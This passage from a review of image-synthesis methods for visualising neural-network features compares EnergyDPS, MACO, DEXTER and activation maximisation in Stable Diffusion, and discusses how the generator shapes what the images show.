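All six raters scored EnergyDPS highest, but by very different margins. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The raters also agreed slightly more with one another when describing EnergyDPS's images. In a later layer, EnergyDPS's lead over MACO on QualiCLIP almost disappeared, with scores of 0.428 and 0.427.

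These results show that the images are clearer than MACO's, but they are much weaker evidence that the images are faithful in the stronger sense. Any good photograph would score well on the quality measures, whatever the feature responds to. The raters judged whether four images shared a concept, but nobody had to use that concept to predict the feature's activation on a new photograph. The raters also did not rate real photographs, and the researchers did not compare the images with photographs layer by layer.

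The comparison also shows features near their extremes. For one feature, ordinary images from the diffusion model had an average activation of about 0.001, far below the 16 used in the comparison. The formula could show how a feature responds at moderate levels, where people guided by older pictures did badly, but this was not tested in the main results.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO. Searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds, but one search could record the activations of every feature, so for anyone studying thousands of features, finding photographs would be much faster than generating images.

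### What the generator contributes

As with Goh's pictures from Yahoo's filter, the set can contain only images that the generator can make, because the formula for q multiplies by p. Suppose the generator in the tennis example had been trained without pictures of balls, and made unrelated images in place of the 1% that had balls. At β = 3, the set would then be 67% courts and 33% unrelated images, and the same feature would look like a court detector instead of a ball detector.

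The generator also determines the relative frequency of images that activate the feature equally, because the formula leaves that frequency as it was in p. A generator that nearly always draws tennis balls on grass will still do so, even if grass has no effect on the feature.

Zhou and colleagues show how much this freedom allows. They added a second goal, which was to produce images that CLIP matched with a description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images changed greatly. They use this result to argue against adding outside goals, such as a class label or a prompt. The same argument applies to the diffusion model, since its preference for some images over others also comes from outside DINOv3.

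They tested this by replacing the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which they take as a sign that a narrow generator can distort the pictures. But NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74, and both scores stayed higher than MACO's. Quality scores therefore can't be used to determine where the content of a picture came from.

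A more direct test would be to change the doubtful detail and measure the activation again. If replacing the grass with sand has no effect, the grass came from the generator. Researchers could also make sets of pictures with several generators trained on different image collections and look for what the sets have in common. Neither test would show whether the network also responds to images that none of the generators produce, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

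### DEXTER: searching through words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt instead of an image. The language model BERT fills the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a … with … and …". Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into an image, and the classifier under study scores it. The method passes the gradient of that score back through Stable Diffusion to adjust a short list of numbers that steers BERT's choice of words. A chatbot then describes 50 successful images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

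Because the optimised prompt is made of words, a researcher can compare it with a plain prompt, which makes the generator's contribution easier to see. For 30 ImageNet classes, Carnemolla and colleagues counted how many of 100 images the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Prompt | Classes with relevant features | Classes with false cues | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
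| DEXTER's prompt | 87.9 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

For the classes with relevant features, the class name alone did almost as well, since Stable Diffusion can already generate a lion from the word "lion". The gain came almost entirely from classes for which the classifier relied on false cues, such as a background. For those classes, a picture can reveal something about the classifier that the name does not.

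Adding cues from the written reports to the plain prompts raised the average to 81.1. The score for snorkel mask images rose from 41 to 94 when the prompt also mentioned young people and sharks. Carnemolla and colleagues take the increase as evidence that the reports describe real cues. But the longer prompt may have just produced a clearer view of someone wearing a snorkel. A fair control would add equally plausible words that the report had not suggested.

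A test with a known answer is more convincing. In the Waterbirds collection, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. Without access to the training photographs, DEXTER produced the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds.

Many inner features, unlike backgrounds, are hard to name. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, tested by the developers of a rival method, but the result fits DEXTER's own user study. People in that study matched DEXTER's images to a classifier's heat maps more often by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's more often by shape,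 colour and texture.

### Features inside the generator

Diffusion models also have features that nobody can read directly. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied activation maximisation to sparse-autoencoder features in one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion. Here the researchers want to study the generator's own tendencies, so these don't count as contamination.

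Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the image, so the search adjusts that form instead of the pixels. A feature can also play different roles early and late in the removal of noise, so the researchers made separate pictures for up to three stages where the feature was most often among the strongest.

Images synthesised for feature 9984 consistently showed coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated the feature had no object or texture in common, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski noticed their shared diagonal layout only with the help of the synthesised images. This is a rare case in which synthesised images seem to have helped researchers see a pattern that was hard to spot in real examples.

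The search produced only noise unless it began from an image that Stable Diffusion had made while the researchers amplified the same feature. Some of what appears in the final picture could therefore come from the starting image. In one early trial, a starting image contained a house-like pattern that seemed meaningful, but it also appeared for unrelated units with the same random seed. Szokalski and Modrzejewski recognised the pattern as an artefact and used a stronger setting.

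They also chose their settings by eye. One feature changed from a muddy texture into cables when they strengthened the random shifts, and they preferred the cables partly because real examples also contained them. This match offers some protection against Crook's objection to tuning, but using the examples to choose settings makes them less useful as an independent check. A better check for the diagonal feature would be to feed the model drawn strokes at many angles, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves, and measure whether the activation falls as the strokes turn away from the diagonal.
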